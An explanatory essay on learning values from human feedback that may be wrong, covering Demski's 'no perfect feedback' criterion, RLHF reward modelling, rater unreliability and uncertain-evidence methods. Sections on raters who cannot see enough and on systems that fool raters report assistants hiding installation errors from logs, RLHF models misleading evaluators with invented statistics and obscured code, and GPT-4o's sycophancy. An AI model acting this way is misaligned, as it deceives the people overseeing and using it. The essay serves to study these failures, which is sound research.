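# No Perfect Feedback: How AI Systems Can Learn Values from Human Feedback That May Be Wrong and May Need Rereading

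## What it means to say that no feedback is perfect

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots rely on human feedback to show those systems what to do. People give this feedback by rating answers, picking the better of two, correcting mistakes, writing example answers and setting rules. Some researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want, study what a system can learn from such feedback when any piece of it may be wrong.

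A shopping experiment shows the difficulty. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, recruited 200 people online, gave them requirements such as "must have 8K resolution", and let them question a chatbot about products whose features they could not see. Each shopper decided whether to buy something and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and all the shoppers rated the chatbot again. Half of them had used a chatbot trained on judgements that another language model, standing in for customers, made right at the end of a conversation. That chatbot's average rating fell from 3.74 the first time to 2.65 the second. Its regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to keep or return the item, was 0.64.

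A shopper who gave a 4 and then a 2 was honestly rating, the first time, the purchase she thought she had made. But a developer who stored only the first rating would train the next chatbot on a judgement she no longer holds.

*No Perfect Feedback* claims that any label, correction or instruction a person gives an AI system may be mistaken, and that its meaning may become clear only later. A system that learns from people should therefore be able to learn without treating any one piece of feedback as certain.

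### How ratings become a training signal

Developers collect feedback because nobody knows how to write down everything people want. In value learning, the AI system instead infers what people want from evidence about them. The best-known method in this spirit is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF emerged mainly as a way to handle goals that are hard to specify.

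1. Developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and train it further on example answers, until it follows instructions.
2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people compare or rank them. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how good people would find an answer.
3. The language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself.

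In the third step, the reward model replaces the raters. Training can continue without anyone looking at the new answers, so a mistake in the comparisons can shape answers that no rater ever saw.

Besides using RLHF, developers now train models at this stage on tasks with checkable answers and on artificial data generated from written specifications. Human feedback still has a central role, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use the chatbot Claude.

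To get from comparisons to scores, developers need an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they prefer. The standard one is the Boltzmann model: people choose better options more often, with a probability that grows exponentially with the option's value. For a choice between two answers it gives a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

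Here r(A) and r(B) are the values of the two answers. The formula predicts that people will choose A 50% of the time if the values are equal, about 73% of the time if A's value is higher by 1, and about 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. To train a reward model, developers work backwards from recorded choices to find the scores that would have made those choices most probable. In the usual version, which *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) sets out, training minimises the average of −log P over all the recorded comparisons. So if 80 raters out of 100 prefer A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39 in A's favour.

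The formula allows for only one kind of error, which is that raters sometimes pick the worse answer, and do so more often when the answers are close. It uses a single scoring function r for every rater and every occasion, and "A over B" always means that A probably has the higher value. It has no term for what the rater knew at the time, whether she was guessing, or what she took the question to be.

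The shopping experiment shows how much a missing term like that can matter. Liang and colleagues also trained a second chatbot, on judgements made after a simulation of what happened next. Right after the conversation, shoppers rated the two chatbots almost identically, at 3.74 and 3.69. Once buyers knew what they had bought, the averages were 2.65 and 3.71. A reward model fitted to the early ratings would score the two chatbots about the same, and ten times as many early ratings would only make that result more precise.

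### Demski's criterion

In November 2020 the alignment researcher Abram Demski published a research agenda called *Learning Normativity*. Normativity is his term for correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should". He distinguished learning it from value learning, because norms come out of negotiation between people and need not maximise any particular set of values, and from imitation, because people don't always do what they themselves think correct. The distinction from value learning matters little for the reliability of feedback, because a learner faces the same unreliable evidence whether it is trying to learn one person's values or a community's norms.

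In statistics and machine learning, a gold standard is a source of judgements that researchers treat as correct for their purposes and check everything else against. Someone who builds a program to read medical scans might use biopsy results this way. Demski's starting point is that a learner of correct behaviour has no such source. Teachers make mistakes, instructions can be wrong, demonstrations can be imperfect, dictionaries contain misprints, and something can corrupt the reward signal on its way to the learner. He considers human approval good evidence of what is right, but he does not let it define what is right.

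Under the "no perfect feedback" criterion, a system should be able to learn even though any one piece of its data may be corrupt.

The paper's main example is meant to show that people meet this demand all the time, though it may sound impossible. A child learning a language hears speakers who stumble, use the wrong word and abandon sentences halfway. If she simply copied what she heard, in the same proportions, she would learn the mistakes too, but somehow she learns the language mostly without them.

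Adults can tell the child whether a sentence is right, and they are better at recognising correct sentences than at producing them, but their judgements are fallible too. They can also teach her rules, but the rules hold only in most cases and no one has a complete set. Linguists have long tried to state what any native speaker can do without thinking. The child can learn a lot about correct grammar from common usage, adult judgements and explicit rules, though correct grammar can differ from each of them. Almost everyone learns it anyway, and some people come to write better than those who taught them.

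In June 2021 Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, pointed out a weakness in the example, arguing that language as a whole has no single correct usage. Journalism and fiction have different standards, which often conflict, and attempts to set rules for everyone usually have a social or political purpose. On this view, a system with superhuman command of language would be outdoing people at many separate tasks, each with its own norms, rather than approaching some ideal English.

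The objection is right about language, but the example still largely works, because a child can tell a slip of the tongue from what the speaker was trying to say without needing one ideal English. The objection does show that feedback can only be wrong relative to some standard. This was easy in the shopping experiment, since the researchers had written down the requirement and could check the product against it. No such list exists for most of what people want from AI systems. The most usable substitute is probably the person's own later view, so that feedback counts as wrong if the person who gave it would withdraw it after learning more or thinking longer. This test is workable, but the later view is itself another piece of feedback.

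A Bayesian learner, which holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives, can use any data, including imperfect feedback, if it starts with the right assumptions about how the data relate to the truth. Demski worries about where those assumptions come from. He suggests that a system learning them from people would get them almost right, but not entirely, because people do not fully endorse their own reactions. He leaves open whether almost right would be good enough for safety.

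### Uncertain and reinterpretable feedback

*Learning Normativity* lists two further criteria under the heading of no perfect feedback.

Uncertain feedback is feedback that people can give, and a learner can take, with less than full confidence. A rater should be able to say "probably A", and later evidence should be able to outweigh her answer. Demski thinks someone who is certain of something should also be able to tell the system so, but the system must be able to learn a great deal even if nobody is ever certain.

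Reinterpretable feedback also requires the learner to have hypotheses about what the feedback means, which it can revise for old feedback as well as new. In one of Demski's examples, a system learns that his feedback is worse right before lunch. Another example is the word "weird", which often means "unusual" and sometimes means "bad". When people say that they don't understand something, they often mean that they don't endorse it. Demski also wants labels to remain useful when a system's categories change. If a system stops finding the distinction between fruit and vegetables useful, it should keep whatever it learned from thousands of labels that used that distinction.

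Suppose a rater has judged 1,000 answers, 100 of them just before lunch. If the learner treats the feedback as merely uncertain, it might give every judgement 90% confidence and override a bad pre-lunch judgement only after getting enough other evidence about that particular answer. If it can also reinterpret the feedback, learning that the rater is less reliable before lunch lowers its confidence in all 100 judgements at once, with no new evidence about any of the answers. Reinterpretation can also change what a comment is taken to mean. If the learner finds out that this rater uses "weird" for "unusual", a comment that had counted against an answer may stop counting against it altogether.

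Demski acknowledges that the algorithm he sketched in the same agenda fails on this point, since it turns each piece of feedback into a permanent change. He later took the broader idea in another direction in *complete feedback*, a post about systems that let a trainer make any correction.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"No feedback is perfect" can mean that some feedback is wrong. Few people would dispute this, and by itself it doesn't require a new theory. Developers could delete the wrong items if they were marked, or average out the mistakes by collecting more ratings if they were random.

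A stronger claim is that nobody can tell in advance which items of feedback are wrong. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports an example from ChatGPT's training data. OpenAI's researchers had a language model critique answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When a critique named a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique in hand. In 24% of these cases, they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

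The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the 24% comes from answers that the critic had already picked out. Still, nothing about the bad ratings had set them apart beforehand. The second look is not a gold standard either, since the same paper warns that critics that remove some human biases may introduce new ones.

Waiting for people to retract their ratings doesn't help much, because those who never find out they were misled have no reason to do so. In feedback from Claude's users, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which people had visibly adopted false beliefs received a thumbs-up more often than average. Conversations in which people had acted on the AI's words, often with regret, received one much less often.

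Another claim is that the meaning of feedback can change for people as they learn, even when they have made no mistake. For example, a new manager might tell her AI assistant to keep messages to colleagues "professional", which she at first takes to mean formal. After a year she realises that she cared about treating people with respect, and that formal messages sometimes get in the way of it. She would still give the same instruction, but she would now reject many of the messages it once led her to approve. A search for bad data might well miss the instruction, because nothing was wrong with it when she gave it. The shoppers' case is different because their requirement stayed the same and only their knowledge of the product changed.

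In the discussion below *Learning Normativity*, a reader wondered whether grammar rules fall short mostly because languages change. Demski replied that even if English stopped changing, it would still have rules that nobody could state in full, and speakers would still make mistakes. He added that people who keep correcting their usage by their own sense of good usage will end up changing the language, even if they think they are only removing imperfections.

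### When the feedback arrives

If people revise their judgements, it matters whether a system can still receive the revisions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates offline RLHF, which has only a set of comparisons collected beforehand, from online RLHF, which can gather more comparisons adaptively. Similar terms apply to feedback of every kind:

- **One-shot feedback** is feedback that developers collect entirely before training, adding none after they have seen how the system behaves.
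- **Online feedback** is feedback that people give during training or use, in response to what the system does.
- **One-shot value specification** means fixing an AI system's goal, or the procedure that determines its goal, once, with no later correction.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), commercial developers usually keep updating the comparisons and the reward models rather than running the three steps of RLHF in a single pass.

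One-shot feedback and one-shot value specification can also occur separately. A developer could train a system on a single batch of comparisons and still be able to retrain it later with a different goal. Another could collect online feedback for a year and then make the system's goal permanent.

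## How human feedback goes wrong

Whether a developer can repair a wrong rating depends on what caused it. If a rater clicked the wrong button, a few more raters will outvote her. If most raters trust a confident tone, additional raters will mostly repeat the mistake. A rater who judges well based on what she can see may still reward an assistant that kept an error message off her screen.

### Disagreement and second thoughts

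The simplest way to test raters is to show them the same thing twice. In a test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They stuck with 74% of the answers they had first called "much better" but only 59% of those they had called "slightly better", which is close to the 50% expected by chance. Ten people is a small sample, but because of this result the researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences.

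Agreement between different people has long been modest too. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 project that helped establish RLHF, it tended to turn away candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) puts agreement between researchers and raters at 63% on HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons. Wu's 50 participants matched that collection's labels only 56.1% of the time.

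How much people agree when they judge AI answers depends on what they are asked. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. It found 0.94 for whether a chatbot had refused to answer but 0.64 for whether it had its facts wrong, which takes more work to check. For *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared 23 pairs of answers. Their agreement on single pairs ranged from 40% to 100%, though the researchers had picked most of the pairs because AI judges disagreed about them.

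Raters can disagree without making mistakes. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two chatbot answers were, from 1 to 5. Their agreement with each other was low, at 0.373 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when they saw a pair again much later, with the two answers in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. The raters seem to have had consistent but different ideas of what "similar" means. Averaging their scores may therefore produce a rating that none of them would give.

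Other ratings may not reflect any opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched a public dataset called PRISM for people who had scored the same exchange more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. The researchers concluded that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, and that people had made up their minds on the spot in another 14. These classifications are the researchers' judgement and cover only cases they had already found to be inconsistent.

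Asking raters to explain themselves may not catch such slips. Wu's participants chose the better of two answers and then justified their choice on a new page. In four trials per person, that page secretly showed the answer they had rejected instead. Participants noticed the swap in only 9% of these 200 trials. One had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. The experiment suggests that a fluent justification is weak evidence that the rater had a good reason when choosing. It doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, because nobody swaps answers like this in real data collection.

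Still, slips can largely disappear once developers pool enough ratings. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared different ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers. The researchers repeatedly split the ratings at random into two halves and estimated the crowd's preferences from each. The two estimates matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.975 when the advertisements were labeled and 0.966 when they weren't. But both halves came from the same crowd, so this test cannot detect a mistake that the whole crowd makes.

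### Biases that raters share

Inconsistent ratings can also be biased in one direction. In PluriHarms, another dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable judgements make content look less harmful than it is. Some of the effect may come from the scale, since a person who scores nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent.

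Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave language models hidden instructions, some to sound authoritative and others to sound cautious and unsure, and had online workers mark the errors in the models' answers. For comparison, the researchers checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves, though they admit that their own labels may not be entirely unbiased.

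The workers missed factual errors in general, more of them in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. So a developer who relied on the workers to find the more accurate style would have chosen the wrong one.

People who rated overall quality from 1 to 5 had similar blind spots. Their scores fell most when an answer refused a reasonable request, and much less when it contained a factual error. Workers also let one fault affect how they judged another. When the researchers inserted an answer to a different question, workers rightly marked it as irrelevant but also marked it as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge the facts independently of the request.

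Hosking and colleagues found that answers' overall scores rose with their assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show which caused which, since good answers may sound more confident. But Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness faster than quality, because the models also differed in other ways. They suggest using trained raters with an incentive to be accurate, or combining several people's judgements more carefully.

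A reward model can also favour a style that no rater showed a preference for. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after flipping some of its labels at random. With half of them flipped, the labels contained no information about which answers were better, yet the models' scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with answer length, compared with 0.16 for the original labels.

Replacing people with AI judges swaps one set of biases for another. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared answers that drew on stored information about them with answers that didn't. When the chatbot was told to use that information where relevant, people preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the plain one 41.9%. When it was told to personalise whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. AI judges chose the personalised answers substantially more often than people did. They can also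 be too agreeable. When Wu put social pressure on thirteen AI judges to change a verdict, the typical judge gave in about 91% of the time.

### Raters who cannot see enough

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives an example in which the rater correctly judges everything she sees and training still goes wrong. An assistant is setting up a user's computer, and the rater sees only a log of the setup. The assistant installs the drivers for a graphics card and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit that lets programs use the card for computing.

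The assistant can install CUDA with an ordinary command that logs both success and failure, or it can add a few characters that send any error messages where nobody will read them. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same either way. If it fails and the assistant has hidden the error, the log ends with the successful driver installation, as if the assistant had never tried to install CUDA.

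If stopping after the drivers is worth 0, a visible failure in the paper's example is worth −5. A hidden failure is worth −5 − r, where r is the extra harm from the user not knowing about the problem. If r is 5 and a rater who sees the short log thinks there is a 20% chance that it hides a failure, she will value the log at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−10) = −2, whatever actually happened.

| What happens | What the log shows | True value | Value to the rater |
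|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant stops after the drivers | Drivers installed | 0 | −2 |
| CUDA fails and the log records it | Drivers installed, then an error | −5 | −5 |
| CUDA fails and the assistant hides it | Drivers installed | −10 | −2 |

When an installation fails, the assistant therefore scores −5 for leaving the error in the log and −2 for hiding it. Hiding errors doesn't lower the score when the installation succeeds, so training favours the command that hides them. This happens whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 50% here. The reward model has learned the rater's judgements accurately, but she is judging the log, and the user needs a working computer.

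A more suspicious rater causes a different problem. At 80% suspicion, the rater values the short log at −8, and the assistant no longer gains by hiding errors. But an assistant that stops after the drivers, without hiding anything, produces the same short log. If CUDA is very unlikely to install, stopping is the right decision, but training will push the assistant to attempt the installation anyway and leave the errors visible. In another of the paper's examples, training leads an assistant to prove that an installation worked by printing long reports the user doesn't want.

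Lang and colleagues show that these two failures cover every case of a certain kind. The argument starts from how good a system looks to the rater, on average:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If RLHF produces a system that looks at least as good as the best possible one but is actually worse, the rater must either overestimate it more than she would the best system or underestimate it less. The first case is called deceptive inflating and the second overjustification, and a system can show both. This theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log. It doesn't require any intention to deceive, and it holds even if developers collect unlimited comparisons.

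These mathematical results assume an idealised rater, so we can't use them to estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. Lang and colleagues expect real raters to do at least as badly. The shoppers who rated a chatbot highly until they learned what they had bought were missing information, much like the rater with the log. The direct fix is to give raters that information. A learner with a good model of what raters believe can sometimes compensate for what they don't know.

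### Systems that learn to fool their raters

In the CUDA example, what the rater can see stays fixed while the assistant learns. But a language model writes the text that people rate, so training can also make that text harder to judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how much worse people became at spotting a model's errors after RLHF.

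The study used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote programs, and ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. The students could run the program and write their own tests.

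For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model on judgements of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
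|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often after RLHF, but the models had barely improved at the tasks. On a choice between two answers, people were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

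On programming, the evaluators spent slightly longer after RLHF than before and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators got worse, depending on the set-up, so the results don't depend on a few gullible people. The researchers also trained models with the true answers as the reward. Those models did improve, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

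After RLHF, the models' errors got past evaluators in several ways. One model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read, so the student evaluators relied more on tests. Some of these programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests in training.

Earlier kinds of gaming were easier to notice. Wen and colleagues cite a model that had learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, to write long answers of lower quality. A developer might spot that by reading a few answers, but this check is much less useful when the model has become good at persuading readers.

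The experiment has limits. The models were small by 2024 standards, and the time limits were tight. The programming reward also imitated people who test carelessly, so it is less surprising that the model learned to exploit careless testing. The reading results with Chatbot Arena votes are harder to dismiss, because developers actually use such votes.

The problem appeared in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they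 want to hear.

Before release, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

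OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. But users' approval misled the company twice, first as part of the reward and then as a reason to release the model. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI later said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good.

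Later findings showed that Claude's users were also unusually likely to approve of conversations that had misled them, so the problem doesn't seem limited to one company. Wu also showed how a bad reward model can make answers appear to improve when they haven't. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model selected the one it scored highest from samples of increasing size. A reward model trained with half its labels flipped chose no better than chance, as judged by one trained on the original labels, but its own scores for the answers it chose kept rising as the samples grew.

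### What more ratings can repair

The raters who came back after three days give a rough idea of what averaging can do. Suppose a rater picks the answer she generally prefers with probability q, independently each time, and never calls a tie. She will agree with herself with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.68 when q is 0.8. If five raters like her share a preference, their majority will pick the preferred answer 94% of the time, and with eleven raters the figure is about 99%. A reward model can average in a similar way across related comparisons, even if each pair gets only one rating.

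Random mistakes in the labels weaken a reward model's scores. Wu found that flipping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers in a small reward model, and that halving it in a larger one took about 33%. The Boltzmann model predicts a similar drop. If 95% of raters prefer A over B, the gap between their scores is 2.94. After 16% of the labels flip at random, about 81% of the recorded choices favour A and the gap is 1.42. A still scores higher, and with enough data the reward model will rank the answers correctly.

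Mistakes do more damage when they cluster among close calls. When Wu flipped the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest, the reward models lost nearly all their signal, but flipping the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Reversing every close call is more extreme than ordinary carelessness, since a rater who guessed would still be right half the time. However, a shared bias could lead raters to misjudge many close calls in the same way.

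Extra raters wouldn't help with the hidden CUDA error either, because each would read the same log and, with the same 20% suspicion, value it at −2.

When more than half of all raters would accept a wrong answer, adding raters makes a majority vote more likely to accept it too. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, individual evaluators accepted wrong answers 46.7% of the time before RLHF with the Chatbot Arena votes and 70.2% of the time afterward. If every wrong answer were equally convincing and the evaluators judged independently, a majority vote of eleven evaluators would accept a wrong answer 41% of the time before RLHF and 92% of the time afterward.

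## Treating feedback as evidence of limited strength

Developers who can't tell which labels are wrong can still stop a learner from trusting any one label completely. *Learning Normativity* lists three existing tools that help: Jeffrey updates and virtual evidence, from probability theory, and soft labels, from machine learning. All three let later evidence outweigh a label, but they differ in how much a label counts and how several labels combine.

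### What "90% sure" means

Suppose an AI assistant estimates a 20% chance that archiving a user's old messages is a good plan. The user labels the plan "good". If the assistant treats that label as certain to be correct, its estimate rises to 100% and never comes down, because Bayes' rule multiplies odds and infinite odds stay infinite whatever the later evidence.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed an alternative in 1965, for cases such as looking at something by candlelight, when an observer can't be sure what she saw. In a Jeffrey update, the person states how probable it is that the label is true, and the learner adopts that number. It then adjusts its other beliefs to fit. If q is the new probability that the plan is good, the new probability of any other claim x is:

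P_new(x) = q × P(x if the plan is good) + (1 − q) × P(x if the plan is bad)

Virtual evidence, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988, leaves the final probability to the learner. The person gives only a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the label supports the claim. A ratio of 9 to 1 means that she would be nine times as likely to give this label to a good plan as to a bad one. The learner multiplies:

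new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 9 gives 2.25, which is a probability of about 69%. If the user had asked for a Jeffrey update to 90%, the resulting odds would be 9.

Now the assistant finds a message in which the user complains about losing old conversations. If such a message is 20 times as likely when the plan is bad as when it is good, the assistant divides its odds that the plan is good by 20.

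| How the assistant takes the label | Probability that the plan is good, after the label | After contrary evidence of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| As certain | 1 | 1 |
| As a Jeffrey update to 90% | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| As virtual evidence of 9 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

The two uncertain versions look similar, since 90% is the same as odds of 9 to 1, but the person has to specify different things in each. A Jeffrey update that moves an assistant from 20% to 90% is equivalent to evidence of 36 to 1 for the plan. If the assistant had started at 99%, the same update would have lowered its confidence, as though the user had given evidence of 11 to 1 against the plan. Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, trace the difference between the two methods to how people specify the evidence. Jeffrey's rule requires its effect on the learner's beliefs, which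 depends on what the learner believed before, while Pearl's method requires only its strength.

Demski prefers virtual evidence because a trainer has to be confident that 90% is the right final probability before asking for a Jeffrey update. Demski expects this to be a big problem in practice.

The methods can give very different answers. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, gives the example of a disease that 1% of people have and a test that detects 90% of cases but gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. Someone reads the result in poor light and is 80% sure that it is positive. Jeffrey's rule sets the probability that the test was positive at 80%, which makes the chance of disease 12%. Pearl's method treats the reading as 4 to 1 evidence that the test was positive. Because only about 6% of all tests come out positive, this evidence raises the probability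 that this one did to just 20%, which makes the chance of disease 3%.

Both answers can be right, depending on what the reader meant. If she had already considered how rare positive tests are, 80% is her conclusion, and the learner shouldn't adjust for that rarity again. If she was only describing how the result looked, the learner still has to account for it. A rater's "50%" is ambiguous in the same way. Treated as virtual evidence, it is a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1 and changes nothing. Treated as a Jeffrey update, it raises the archiving plan's probability from 20% to 50%, even if she only meant that she had no idea.

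Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, found the same confusion in the sciences. If someone times a falling ball at 0.5 seconds, plus or minus 0.05, the error could describe uncertainty about the true time or how far a measurement tends to stray from it. In their view, Jeffrey's rule should be used for a statement about the quantity itself, and virtual evidence for a statement about how well each possible value explains the evidence. Their experiments show that a wrong reading can change the results. If a feedback form includes only the question "How confident are you?", it is unclear which kind of statement the rater is making.

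### When the last label wins

Suppose one reviewer gives the archiving plan 90% and another gives it 30%. If the assistant makes two Jeffrey updates, it ends up with the probability given by whichever reviewer it heard last, because, as Munk and colleagues show, a second Jeffrey update about the same thing overwrites the first. With virtual evidence, the assistant multiplies its odds by 9/1 and by 3/7 and arrives at 49% in either order.

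The order of feedback can matter even when the reviewers agree. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being accurate, a 50% chance of being helpful, and an 80% chance of being both or neither. A rater sets accuracy to 90%, which raises helpfulness to 74%. She then sets helpfulness to 90%, which raises accuracy to 94%. If she had given the same two ratings in the opposite order, the answer would have finished at 94% for helpfulness and 90% for accuracy.

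Overwriting is sometimes what a person wants, even though it looks like a defect. Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as a way to correct beliefs and Pearl's as a way to improve them. The shopper who gave a chatbot a 4 changed it to a 2 after she found out what she had bought, so the second rating should have replaced the first. If the ratings had come from two different shoppers, a learner should have counted both. Jacobs admits that his advice about when to use each rule remains vague.

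Order-independence also has a drawback. In *Commutativity or Holism?*, Weisberg argues that neither ordinary Bayesian updating nor Jeffrey's rule can satisfy two widely held demands at once, namely that the order of the evidence shouldn't affect the conclusion and that what an experience supports should always depend on background assumptions. The same tension appears when a learner gives a rater's labels a fixed likelihood ratio of 9 to 1. The order of her labels then makes no difference, but each label keeps its full strength even if the learner later finds out that she was rushing. This is why Demski thinks Jeffrey updates and virtual evidence allow feedback to be uncertain but not reinterpretable.

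### Soft labels

A soft label gives a learner probabilities instead of a single answer. In Demski's example, an image is 90% likely to be a cat and 9% likely to be a dog, with the last 1% spread over everything else. A soft label can carry more information than "cat", because it also shows that the animal looks a little like a dog. Some methods use this extra information to teach a system more categories than it has examples.

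For a comparison between answers A and B, a developer can use a soft label q, the probability that A is better, and train the model's own prediction p to minimise:

−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest when p = q. With q at 0.9, the best-fitting gap between the scores of A and B is about 2.2. An ordinary label sets q to 1, which no finite gap can match exactly, so training keeps pushing the scores apart until other data or a built-in penalty stops it.

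Soft labels resemble Jeffrey updates, since both specify the probability that the learner should reach. But successive Jeffrey updates leave the learner at the last probability specified, while training on a whole dataset averages the labels. Labels of 0.9 and 0.3 for the same pair lead to a prediction of 0.6, and ten labels of 0.9 lead to 0.9. Averaging is sensible if all ten raters relied on the same information. If they reached their opinions separately, their agreement should make the learner more confident than any one of them, but averaging keeps the prediction at 0.9.

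### Comparisons with an error rate

The Boltzmann model already treats comparisons as uncertain, but mainly when the answers have similar scores. If A's score is 10 higher than B's, the predicted chance that a rater chooses B is about 1 in 22,000. People click the wrong button much more often than that. When they do, training can distort many other scores to make the wrong click more probable under the model.

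Developers can add a flip rate e, the chance that a recorded choice is the reverse of what the Boltzmann model would have produced. If s is the Boltzmann probability that a rater chooses A, the probability of seeing A in the data becomes:

P = (1 − e)s + e(1 − s)

With e at 0.1, P stays between 10% and 90%. The stray vote for B used to add 10 to the usual training loss, −log P. It now adds at most 2.3, and widening the gap further adds almost nothing, so the model no longer has to fit that label.

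A model given the flip rate can also correct for the way random mistakes shrink scores. If random flips in 16% of the labels cut A's share of the recorded choices from 95% to about 81%, the model can solve the equation for s and recover the full gap of 2.94.

The method still needs a fairly accurate flip rate, though. If the developer assumes 10%, the estimated gap is 2.0. If she assumes 19%, it is 5.0. At 20%, no finite gap fits, because that many flips would limit agreement to 80%. In this case, overestimating the noise distorts the estimate more than underestimating it by the same amount.

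Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan used a different correction in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), an early paper on this problem. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. If L(A) is the ordinary loss for a label that favours A and L(B) is the loss for the opposite label, their corrected loss for a recorded choice of A is:

[(1 − e)L(A) − eL(B)] / (1 − 2e)

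To see why it works, suppose the clean label is A. The recorded label is A with probability 1 − e and B with probability e. When the corrected loss is averaged over those two cases, the L(B) terms cancel and leave L(A). With enough data, training therefore has the same target as it would with clean labels.

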